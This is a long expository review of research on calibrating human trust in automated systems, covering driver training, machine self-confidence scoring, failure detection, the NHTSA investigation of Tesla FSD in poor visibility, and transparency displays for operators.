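As an event developed, the responsibility group looked at a distracting side task for three seconds or longer 84% less often than the untrained group. When they took over, they did so sooner than either of the other groups. The list of limits had no detectable benefit compared with no training. These results are promising but not settled, because each group had only 13 or 14 people and was tested on the same day as the training. They also don't show that knowing limits is useless, since the responsibility video taught two limits in vivid detail.

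*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) gives more reason for caution. It reports two experiments with 60 drivers each. In the first, everyone learned how the systems work and where they fail. One group also answered questions and received feedback, while another had extra training on distraction, awareness and misplaced trust, similar to the responsibility approach. The second experiment compared videos with instruction in a real car, and also compared watching with practising.

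Every kind of training improved knowledge, with feedback and time in a real car helping most. But no kind led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. This shows that people can score better on a test without making better decisions. It doesn't rule out an effect of training on those decisions, because every group had some training. The findings are consistent with DeGuzman's simulator results, in which training affected how soon people took over but not whether they did.

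Beggiato's thesis recommends giving users as much information as possible, while DeGuzman and Donmez argue against teaching every limit. The difference probably depends largely on how many of the limits drivers later encountered. Beggiato and Krems' drivers encountered the system's problems in a simulator soon after reading about them, which kept the warnings fresh in their minds. A driver taught 41 limits would not encounter them all in an afternoon. A short briefing might work best if it concentrates on the dangerous limits that drivers won't learn from experience in time, which are also the ones that most need repeating. Even drivers who remember these limits may stop watching the road, as crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise suggest.

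### Names, advertising and appearance

Many drivers never see a training video, but they know the name of their car's system. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, surveyed about 2,000 US drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the names of five partial automation systems, without the makers' names, and said what they thought a driver could safely do while using each one. For Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four (Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist). Some drivers also thought it would be safe to nap, 6% with Autopilot and 3% with the others.

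Singer and Jenness (2020), whose experiment DeGuzman describes, trained people on a driving system before letting them drive a car. Some learned about the system as AutonoDrive, from material that was optimistic about its abilities. Others learned about the same system as DriveAssist, from more realistic material. Both versions mentioned its limits. The AutonoDrive group were more likely to expect the car to cope with situations beyond its abilities, and they spent more time with their hands off the wheel. Since the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment cannot show how much effect the name had by itself.

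What an introduction emphasizes can affect drivers even when the system's name stays the same. DeGuzman also describes a simulator study by Körber and colleagues (2018), in which some drivers received an introduction that made takeovers seem rare and not very critical. These drivers trusted the system more than drivers whose introduction stressed its limits, and they took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road. An advertisement that mentions the limits in small print might have a similar effect.

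Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries believed that advertising overstates what driver-assistance systems can do. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which did not measure what advertisements lead drivers to believe. Some places, including California, have restricted misleading names for these systems by law.

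A robot's body can also mislead. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that makers of home robots attract buyers with expressive faces, plush surfaces and carefully selected demonstration videos. Partly because of decades of fiction, people take large eyes and soft features as signs of kindness, and an armoured human shape as a sign of competence, but neither shows how hard the robot grips. In one caregiving study they cite, a single brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased trust in robots. First impressions can also make people expect too little of a robot. They then use it less, so they never discover what it can do.

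### Moving transparency away from the moment of use

Most research on transparency has focused on what to show operators while the machine is working. Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, has argued that operators should instead get much of this information during planning and training beforehand and debriefing afterwards.

One reason to brief operators beforehand is that a machine may weigh thousands of possibilities and act before a person has read the first line of an explanation. Another is that operators under pressure have little attention to spare, an argument that the National Academies' committee also recorded. Busy operators also remember little of what they read. A briefing gives them time to ask questions and to agree with the machine's designers or planners on what it should do. After that, a short signal may be enough. An operator who has already studied a drone's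 plan for a lost radio link needs only to see that the drone has started following it. Human teams also hold briefings before a mission so that they can talk less during it.

*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a US Air Force system that proposes ways to stop small hostile drones. The existing software did not explain why an option was unavailable, and it could act on its own under some conditions, which confused operators who did not know those conditions. In the new design, operators learn in training what the system is for and how it works. A briefing before each mission covers how the system will approach the task, which algorithms it uses and how the surroundings will affect its performance. The display during the mission can then be simpler. A debriefing afterwards reviews what the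 system did and corrects misunderstandings. Operators can ask for more or less detail at every stage.

Barber and colleagues describe a design and a plan for testing it, so there is not yet any evidence from this system that the approach works. The case for it is strongest where conditions are predictable, because a briefing can cover only what somebody foresaw. If the weather turns or the enemy does something new, the operator may keep following a plan that no longer fits. The Ethiopian pilots had received a remedy in advance, but it did not prepare them for how quickly they would need it. A debriefing takes place after the mission, so it cannot help the operator during it.

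Information given in advance can go out of date because machines change, as do the conditions they work in. Carmakers alter driver assistance through software updates, as DeGuzman notes, so a limit that a driver has learned may disappear or a new one may appear. Advance information can reduce what an operator needs to see during a task, but the operator still needs a way to tell when that information no longer applies. Barber and colleagues therefore keep some transparency during the mission.

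### First sessions with robots

Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding" for robots in homes and hospitals, a structured first session in which people experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. They contrast this with partially automated cars, whose drivers learn what the system can do by watching it fail on the first few trips. A session might include situations in which the robot is likely to fail, movements that show it attempting something it cannot do, and a plain statement of how reliable it is. For people who are too wary, it would include demonstrations of what the robot can do.

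Such a session has to stage failures instead of waiting for them. If a robot drops 2% of the cups it hands over and each new user receives 20 cups, only about a third of users will see a drop. The rest may leave more confident in the robot than they arrived.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose checking the result by measuring calibration, which means comparing what people believe about the robot with what engineers have measured. They want researchers to report overestimation and underestimation separately, because overestimation can lead to injury while underestimation mostly wastes a useful machine. They also recommend recording what people do, such as how often they step in or avoid the robot unnecessarily. In one study they cite, people complied with risky requests from a visibly faulty home robot even while rating it less trustworthy.

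The proposal is new, and Pagliarani and colleagues present no trial of it. The closest evidence comes from cars, where hands-on training improved drivers' knowledge more reliably than their decisions. Pagliarani and colleagues also recognise that what users learn in a first session goes out of date. A robot that learns may improve while its user still remembers its early mistakes, or its joints may wear while the user grows more confident with each week that passes without a problem. They therefore call for studies that follow people over repeated use, because a test at the end of the first session would miss both changes.

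## How a machine estimates its own competence

Operators learn in training what a machine can do at that time. A machine that could estimate its chances of success at its current task would give them more up-to-date information. In January 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme with this aim, called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. Autonomous systems at the time could not tell people when a change in the weather or the light had made them less competent. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) asks for learning systems that continuously assess their own performance in fast-changing situations and report it clearly to their human partners.

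Jiangying Zhou, who managed the programme, gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports that it can tell a person from an object in these conditions with 90% accuracy, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The second reports 99% accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts. If the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts, its true accuracy is probably between 94% and 100%, compared with 88% to 92% for the first, so the rider should still choose the second car. If it had made only ten attempts, all correct, its true accuracy could be as low as 69%, and the choice would be much harder. A self-assessment is therefore more useful if it includes the amount of evidence behind it. These figures don't help much, however, if the rain is heavier than any the cars have driven in.

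One product of the programme was MindfuL, software from the defence company BAE Systems that audits another machine-learning system. According to Aviation Today (2020), MindfuL estimates which conditions affect the system's performance and which strategies the system is using, and gives a predicted competency score. It can also detect, at a basic level, when the system is in an environment it was not trained for. This description comes from BAE Systems and does not include how often the scores were right.

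### Five factors in a machine's confidence

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The paper's running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts on a road network where a motorcycle gang will steal the cargo if it catches the truck. Roadside sensors give uncertain readings of the gang's location. A human supervisor, who does not know how the software works, must decide before each trip whether to send the truck.

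The software plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the reward or penalty for the result. A solver program then searches for the plan with the highest expected total reward. Any of these steps can go wrong, so the method grades each one separately.

| Factor | What the software compares | When the truck would get a low grade |
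|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Simulated outcomes with the least the user will accept | The deadline is tight or the truck must make a long detour |
| Solver quality | The plan it found with a required standard for plans | The solver had too little computing time |
| Model quality | Events that the model predicts with events that the sensors observe | The model divides time and space too coarsely |
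| Alignment quality | The goals in the model with what the user meant | The supervisor's instructions were ambiguous |
| Past experience | The present task with records of similar ones | The truck has never made this trip, or did badly last time |

Each factor gets a number on a fixed scale. Designers can report the five numbers separately or combine them into one. Separate numbers help a supervisor decide what to do, since more computing time may raise a low solver score, while a low outcome assessment calls for an easier deadline or another truck. The factors also affect one another. A more detailed model of the roads gives the solver more to search, so improving the model can make the plan worse.

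Israelsen and colleagues work out only two factors in detail, outcome assessment and solver quality. Solver quality is hard to measure because the natural comparison is with the best possible plan, and software that could find that plan would use it. They propose training a second model to predict how well plans should perform on different tasks. They consider alignment and past experience harder to specify, so for those two factors the framework is closer to a research agenda than a working tool.

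Another approach is to list the assumptions behind a machine's design and have the machine check whether each one still holds. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated machine depends on a huge number of assumptions, so checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also cannot list every assumption in advance, and a false one does not always change the outcome. For example, the truck may get through despite a bad forecast if the gang's motorcycles break down. Grading the likely outcomes makes the list unnecessary, although the simulation still contains the assumptions.

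### From simulated trips to a confidence score

For outcome assessment, the software runs its plan many times in its own model and gives each run a number *z*, where higher is better. The user sets the minimum acceptable value, *z*₀. The software then calculates two averages. The upper partial moment (UPM) measures how far runs exceed the minimum, and the lower partial moment (LPM) measures how far they fall short of it:

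UPM = ∫ (*z* − *z*₀) *f*(*z*) d*z*, over all *z* above *z*₀

LPM = ∫ (*z*₀ − *z*) *f*(*z*) d*z*, over all *z* below *z*₀

Here *f*(*z*) is the probability density of the outcomes, which the software estimates from its simulated runs. The outcome assessment is

*I* = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) ÷ (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ),

where *k* controls how steeply the score changes near zero and is set to 1 below. The score is +1 if every run beats the minimum, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance.

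Suppose a delivery robot has 30 minutes to bring a parcel across town. Let *z* be the minutes to spare, so *z*₀ is 0. In 1,000 simulated trips the robot arrives 10 minutes early 600 times, 4 minutes early 250 times and 5 minutes late 100 times. On the other 50 trips it gets stuck, which its operator has decided to count as 40 minutes late. Then

UPM = 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 minutes

LPM = 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.5 minutes

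*I* = (7 − 2.5) ÷ (7 + 2.5) ≈ 0.47.

If the designers have chosen to label scores between 0.25 and 0.75 "good", the operator sees "confidence: good" before sending the robot out.

The robot arrives on time on 85% of the simulated trips, but its score is only 0.47 because the score is not a probability and its failures are large. The score also depends heavily on the standard. If the operator shortens the deadline by five minutes, the same 1,000 trips give about −0.08. If the deadline stays at 30 minutes but getting stuck counts as 100 minutes late, the score is 0.12. An operator who sees "good" without the standard could easily misread it.

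The average outcome, 4.5 minutes early, does not show the risk of arriving late. A robot that always arrived exactly 4.5 minutes early would have the same average but would never be late, and its outcome assessment would be 1. Israelsen and colleagues add that the rewards inside a planning model are partly set by engineers adjusting them until the machine behaves well, so the reward totals may mean little to a user. They also wanted a score that fits how people judge risk. Psychologists have found that people think in gains and losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. A full model of this would need each user's own weights, so Israelsen and colleagues borrowed the simpler ratio of gains to shortfalls from finance.

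This simplification means that very different machines can get the same score. A robot that arrives 1 minute early on 99% of trips and 33 minutes late on the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that arrives 27 minutes early on 10% of trips and 1 minute late on the rest. Another option in the same framework is to count only how often runs meet the standard. That would separate the two robots, at 99% and 10%, but it would treat a parcel that arrives a minute late the same as one that never arrives.

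A variant called generalized outcome assessment ranks outcomes instead of measuring them. With *P*(*z*) as the probability of the outcome ranked *z*, the ratio of gains to shortfalls becomes

Σ (*z* − *z*₀ + 1) *P*(*z*) for ranks at or above *z*₀, divided by Σ (*z*₀ − *z*) *P*(*z*) for ranks below it.

The added 1 means that an outcome that only just meets the standard still raises the score. Suppose the delivery robot's outcomes are ranked 1 for getting stuck, 2 for arriving late and 3 for arriving on time, with rank 3 as the standard. The ratio is 0.85 ÷ (0.10 + 2 × 0.05) = 4.25, which gives a score of about 0.62. Using ranks avoids having to express getting stuck in minutes. But the ranks treat getting stuck as exactly twice as bad as arriving late, and an operator who has to send someone to fetch the robot may disagree.

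In tests on the doughnut truck, the score was lower when the task was harder. Over 10,000 simulated runs of a typical problem, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, and the score was below zero. The truck was already using the best plan for its model, so the supervisor could not have helped by giving it more time to plan. Across three road networks, the score was lowest where the gang blocked every route and highest where the truck had several ways to escape.

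*Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied generalized outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission with several targets. Supervisors of such aircraft often cannot see them and must make decisions from complicated sensor data. The assessments captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered to the mission. This supports using the method to measure the aircraft's ability, but it does not show how much the scores would improve supervisors' decisions.

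A self-assessment made before take-off may become inaccurate during the flight. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes such assessments as poor predictors in changing environments, because the weather, the task or the behaviour of other machines may change after the calculation. Repeating the calculation at regular intervals would catch some of these changes, but it wastes computing power when nothing has changed, and some machines have none to spare. Repeating it only after a trigger, such as a sensor reading far from what the model predicted, takes less computing power.

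### Checking confidence against results

Engineers have to compare a machine's confidence estimates with results to find out how good they are. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the machine succeeds. For example, if a robot arm estimates its chance of success before each of 1,000 attempts to pick something up, it should succeed on 80% of the attempts it rated at 80%, on 60% of those it rated at 60%, and so on.

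| Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The arm is almost calibrated at 95% confidence but overconfident at 80% and 60%. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of attempts at each confidence level. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 6.5 percentage points.

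These gaps can mislead an operator who uses the figures sensibly. An operator who succeeds 75% of the time by hand would leave the second group of objects to the arm, because its estimated success rate is 80%. The arm actually succeeds on only 70% of them, so this choice results in about 15 fewer successes in the 300 attempts.

Neural networks are often overconfident. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much less well calibrated. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities corrected this surprisingly well. Engineers choose that number using images the network did not train on. The division brings the probabilities closer together without changing which answer comes first. Calibration also affects how people respond to a machine. *Self-assessment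 in machines boosts human Trust* attributes a rise in trust to confidence scores that tracked the machine's accuracy better than an ordinary classifier's probabilities did.

Like an operator's trust, a machine's estimates need resolution as well as calibration. If the arm gave its overall success rate of 77% before every attempt, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would not know which objects to pick up by hand. Estimates can also lose their calibration when conditions change. Suppose a pavement robot succeeds on 98% of dry crossings and 66% of wet ones, and its engineers tested it in a month when a quarter of crossings were wet. An estimate of 90% for every crossing would match its overall success rate in the test. In a week of solid rain, the robot would still estimate 90% but succeed only 66% of the time.

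### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An engineer could deal with rain by having the robot recognise that its surroundings have changed. Out-of-distribution detection does this by checking whether an input resembles the machine's training data. It is also useful for machines that have no explicit model for simulating the task, such as those that rely on a neural network to label camera images.

A network's own confidence is a poor measure of its competence. If a classifier has learned only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, it has to divide 100% confidence among those three even when a horse walks onto the road, and it may well give "cyclist" 90%. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune created images that looked to people like television static or abstract patterns, and leading networks labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

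Detectors therefore look for other signs that an image is unfamiliar. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and images of similar things tend to have similar lists. A detector can measure how far a new image's list is from those of the nearest group of training images and flag the image if the distance is too large. Another approach is to train several networks separately on the same data and compare their outputs. These usually match for familiar images, because the training data constrains them, but often differ for unfamiliar ones.

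In either case, designers have to decide how strange a picture must be before the detector flags it. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary pictures, it raises three false flags every two seconds, and the operator will soon ignore it. To raise only about one false flag an hour, it must flag no more than about one ordinary picture in 100,000, but it will then also miss pictures that are only slightly hazy or slightly too bright. Designers can also reduce false flags by waiting until several pictures in a row look strange, but each additional picture delays the warning.

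Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to a machine's competence. A van with unusual paintwork may look like nothing in the training data and still be easy to avoid, while a dark object on dark asphalt may be familiar and very hard to see. A machine that flags only unfamiliar conditions therefore gives its operator no warning of familiar but difficult ones.

### Conformal prediction and asking for help

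A robot may also be unsure what to do in an ordinary kitchen. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented KnowNo, a system that makes a robot ask for help when more than one action is plausible. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

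In KnowNo, a language model proposes several possible next steps and gives each a confidence. Engineers first collect situations, say 99, in which they know the right step. For each situation, they record an error score, 1 minus the confidence the model gave the right step, and they sort the scores from lowest to highest. To include the right step at least 90% of the time, they take the 90th score. (With *n* situations and an accepted error rate ε, they take the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.) If that score is 0.75, the robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the operator.

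Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.50 and the metal one 0.40. Both scores are above 0.25, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had specified the plastic bowl, the scores might have been 0.90 and 0.05, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

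This method is attractive because its guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is not calibrated. A poor model gives larger sets, so it asks more questions, which means more work for the people who have to answer them.

But the guarantee is an average over situations like the ones the engineers collected. Like the pavement robot's 90%, it may not hold in different conditions, such as a home far more cluttered than the test kitchens. KnowNo also works only if the robot has an accurate description of the scene and can carry out the step it chooses. If the camera software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the language model may give a single wrong answer with high confidence, and the robot won't ask for help.

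Many newer robots have no list of options to count, because they run on learned policies, networks that turn camera images directly into movements. In 2025 Chen Xu and colleagues presented FAIL-Detect, which scores how unusual a robot's observations and actions are at each moment compared with earlier successful runs. It uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the task, since what is normal while reaching for a cup may not be normal while lifting it. The detector needs no examples of failure, which are hard to collect and never cover every case. In the same year Qiao Gu and colleagues presented SAFE, which does learn from failures. It uses the internal activity of the robot's network to estimate the chance that the current attempt is failing, and it could detect failures on tasks it had not been trained on.

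The conformal threshold in such detectors limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 fail, and the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of the successful attempts, or about 48. If the detector catches 70% of the failures, it raises 35 true alarms and misses 15 failures. Only tests on real failures can show what share the detector catches, and later failures may differ in kind from those tested.

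### When the monitor has the same blind spots

All these estimates depend on sensors and models that may be wrong. If heavy rain stops the roadside sensors from detecting motorcycles, the doughnut truck's software will register the roads as clear, and its outcome assessment will go up. Israelsen and colleagues' model quality factor is meant to catch this kind of error by comparing predictions with observations, but it would miss this one because the faulty observations match the prediction.

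A program that warns of a machine's failures is less useful if it tends to fail in the same situations as the machine. Suppose low sun makes a car's cameras miss a stopped vehicle in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, and a separate program detects 90% of glare. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the car would miss the vehicle without warning in one of every 1,000 encounters. But the program uses the same cameras, so it may be worse at detecting the glare that hides vehicles. If it detects only 20% of those cases, the car would miss the vehicle without warning in eight of every 1,000 encounters. A test of how well the program detects glare in general would still show 90%.

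An independent source of information helps a car recognize when its camera is unreliable. Radar does not depend on light, for example, and a car can use its clock and map to work out when it will be driving into the sun. But radar adds cost and has false detections of its own, and drivers would learn to ignore a warning that appeared at every sunset.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has raised this problem on public roads. FSD is a partial automation system that relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead, and the driver must keep watching. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation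 (PE24031) into FSD crashes in poor visibility. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which closed a stage of the agency's investigation on 18 March 2026, counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne particles, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency included further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD gave no alert or gave one too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

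At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before braking and another 64 metres while stopping. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs an alert about 109 metres, or 3.6 seconds, before reaching it. An alert in the last second and a half comes too late for the driver to start braking.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report to NHTSA on a fatal crash in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In April 2025 Tesla said that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if it does, dust and fog are different problems, because they block light before it reaches the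 camera.

On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated one. At the time, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also added six more recent incidents that may be related.

The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective. Nine crashes cannot show how often the system works, because an investigation that starts from crashes leaves out the drivers who received a good warning and slowed down. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

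NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests much of the missing information, including the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert, and a description of any conditions that the system cannot recognise. It also asks what Tesla gave up to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in.

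NHTSA also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Drivers might miss a weaker alert even if the system detected the problem perfectly. NHTSA has also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

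Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis, and by early December NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

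## Displays of the machine's plans, reasons and forecasts

Operators can make little use of a machine's estimate of its own competence if they don't know what the estimate refers to. For example, a warning that a route is risky is hard to act on unless the operator knows which route the machine has chosen, why, and what is likely to happen along the way. Much of the research on transparency during a task is about displays of these plans, reasons and forecasts.

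### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, sets out a model that many later experiments use. The model lists what a robot or planning software should display for each of the three parts of situation awareness: perception, understanding and foresight. Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is its forecast of the outcome, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

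Suppose a drone is about to carry blood to a clinic on the far side of a ridge. The direct route is 24 kilometres, but the planning software proposes a 31-kilometre route along the river. The operator must approve the proposal or choose the direct route.

| Level | What the screen shows | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: state and goals | Battery full. Goal: deliver blood to the clinic. Proposed route: river, 31 km | Notice the detour or a wrong destination |
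| 2: reasons | Direct route ruled out: gusts of 14 metres a second on the ridge at 09:10, limit 12. Also considered: battery, closed airspace | Compare the reasons with other information |
| 3: forecasts | Arrival at 10:42, give or take 4 minutes. Battery on landing 22%, probably between 14% and 30%. Chance of keeping the 15% reserve: 92% | Compare the forecast with what the clinic needs |

With level 1 alone, the operator sees a detour but no reason for it, and might overrule the software and send the drone into the gusts. Level 2 shows that the wind reading is an hour old. If a newer report puts the gusts at 8 metres a second, the direct route is safe after all. With level 3, an operator who knows that the clinic needs the blood by 10:30 can see that the river route will take too long. In the last two cases, the display helps because the operator has information that the software lacks.

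In the theory of situation awareness, each part builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues instead treat the levels of transparency as separate kinds of information, and an operator may not need all of them. Someone with a few seconds to decide might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3).

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to raise trust, which should fall if a display reveals that a machine is unreliable. A good display leads operators to accept more of the machine's correct proposals and reject more of its wrong ones. They expect workload to rise because operators have more to read, but think forecasts might offset part of the increase by sparing operators some calculation. Without the level 3 forecasts, the drone's operator would have to work out the arrival time and remaining battery by hand.

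### What a robot shows about its operator

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorts the same kind of information by subject and adds a subject that the three-level model originally left out, the human. Four of Lyons's categories cover what a robot should show about itself and its surroundings, which Lyons calls robot-to-human transparency:

- its purpose and general rules of conduct, such as when it may override a person
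- its current task, progress and abilities
- its method of reaching decisions
- the terrain, weather, threats and deadlines it has registered

One of Lyons's examples is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. If the display shows the robot's current task, the operator can tell whether the hovering is normal, because the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, or a sign that something is wrong, because it is supposed to be returning to base. In another example, the robot reports that its sensors are less reliable at detecting signs of life in mountains, so the operator can send a human search party instead.

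In the other direction, robot-of-human transparency, the robot shows what it has registered about the person. This includes who is responsible for which task, how much autonomy the robot has, and whether the person seems overloaded or tired. The drone's screen might show that the route needs the operator's approval, and that the software will hold the request for two minutes because the operator is dealing with another aircraft. The operator can also use the display to correct mistakes. If the software wrongly classifies someone as overloaded, that person can object before it takes over a task.

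*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later extended the three-level model to cover teamwork and the information a human gives the machine. For example, an operator who sees that a plan rests on three constraints, and knows from an intelligence report that one no longer matters, could tell the software to ignore it. In the blood delivery, the operator could enter the new wind report and get a new plan instead of only rejecting the old one.

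Lyons considers training a good way to teach a robot's purpose and its methods of analysis. That would leave more room on the display for information that changes during the task. Miller makes a similar argument for providing transparency outside the moment of use.

### Accepting and rejecting a machine's plans

In most of the experiments that favour transparency, people judge a machine's proposals. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered another as second choice. Every participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels, including uncertainty.

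In three of every eight missions, the software's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so someone who always took it would have been right only 62.5% of the time. Participants' performance and trust both rose with the level of transparency. With all three levels, they were best at following the software when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They did not take longer or have a higher workload.

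*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up experiment that separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise, but participants responded more slowly as the display showed more. The earlier experiment, by Mercado and colleagues, used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map, while Stowers and colleagues put most of the information in a separate area below the map, as text and sliding scales. Looking back and forth between the map and this area may have slowed participants, though neither experiment compared the two layouts.

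All of this research showed people the software's reasons together with its recommendation, so it could not separate the effects of the two. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), a study at the University of Western Australia, separated them. In each of 120 missions, 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others might discover the vehicle. Hazards on the route, such as traffic, changed these figures.

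One group had only the basic information. A second group also had a bar graph of the software's score for each vehicle. A third group had the same graph with the calculation behind each score, including a symbol for every hazard the software had counted. In half of the missions, the software also recommended a vehicle, and it was right 82.5% of the time.

| Average | Basic information | Scores | Scores and calculation |
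|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Participants chose correctly 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. With both a recommendation and the extra information, they were right 91% of the time. That is better than the students did without the software's advice. It is also better than the 82.5% they would have scored by always following the advice, which suggests that they were checking it.

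Without a recommendation, the extra information did not significantly improve accuracy. Reasons may help only when there is a recommendation to judge, but this conclusion is tentative because the benefit did not differ significantly between the two halves of the experiment. Recommendations also slightly reduced how often participants correctly judged whether the software's information was accurate, from 94% to 93%.

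Although it showed more information, the fuller display was quicker to use than the plain bar graph and felt like less work. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple symbols. A missing symbol showed at a glance that the software had overlooked a hazard, whereas someone looking only at the bars would have had to redo the sum to notice.

In 2024 van de Merwe and colleagues tested 34 professional navigators who supervised a simulated collision-avoidance system for ships, and found that showing more of the system's reasoning improved their situation awareness.

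### When more information stops helping

In other experiments, adding information beyond a certain point brought no benefit or did harm. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes one by Selkowitz and colleagues, in which participants watched a simulated landscape for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays. Adding forecasts to the robot's state and reasons made people better at predicting what it would do and understanding why it was acting as it did. Adding information about uncertainty as well brought no further gain.

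In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues examined how the amount of reasoning a machine displays affects complacency, the tendency to accept its output without checking it. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and software called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One version gave only the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third also showed how old that information was, for example one hour.

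In the first of two experiments, participants were less complacent and chose better routes when the machine gave its reason, and their workload did not increase. When the machine also gave the age of the report, results were about as poor as with no reason at all. Fog may or may not lift within an hour, so the age of a fog report left participants wondering whether it was still accurate, with no way to find out.

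Participants also reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse decisions. Higher trust can therefore be a misleading measure of success, though many studies of transparency use it as one.

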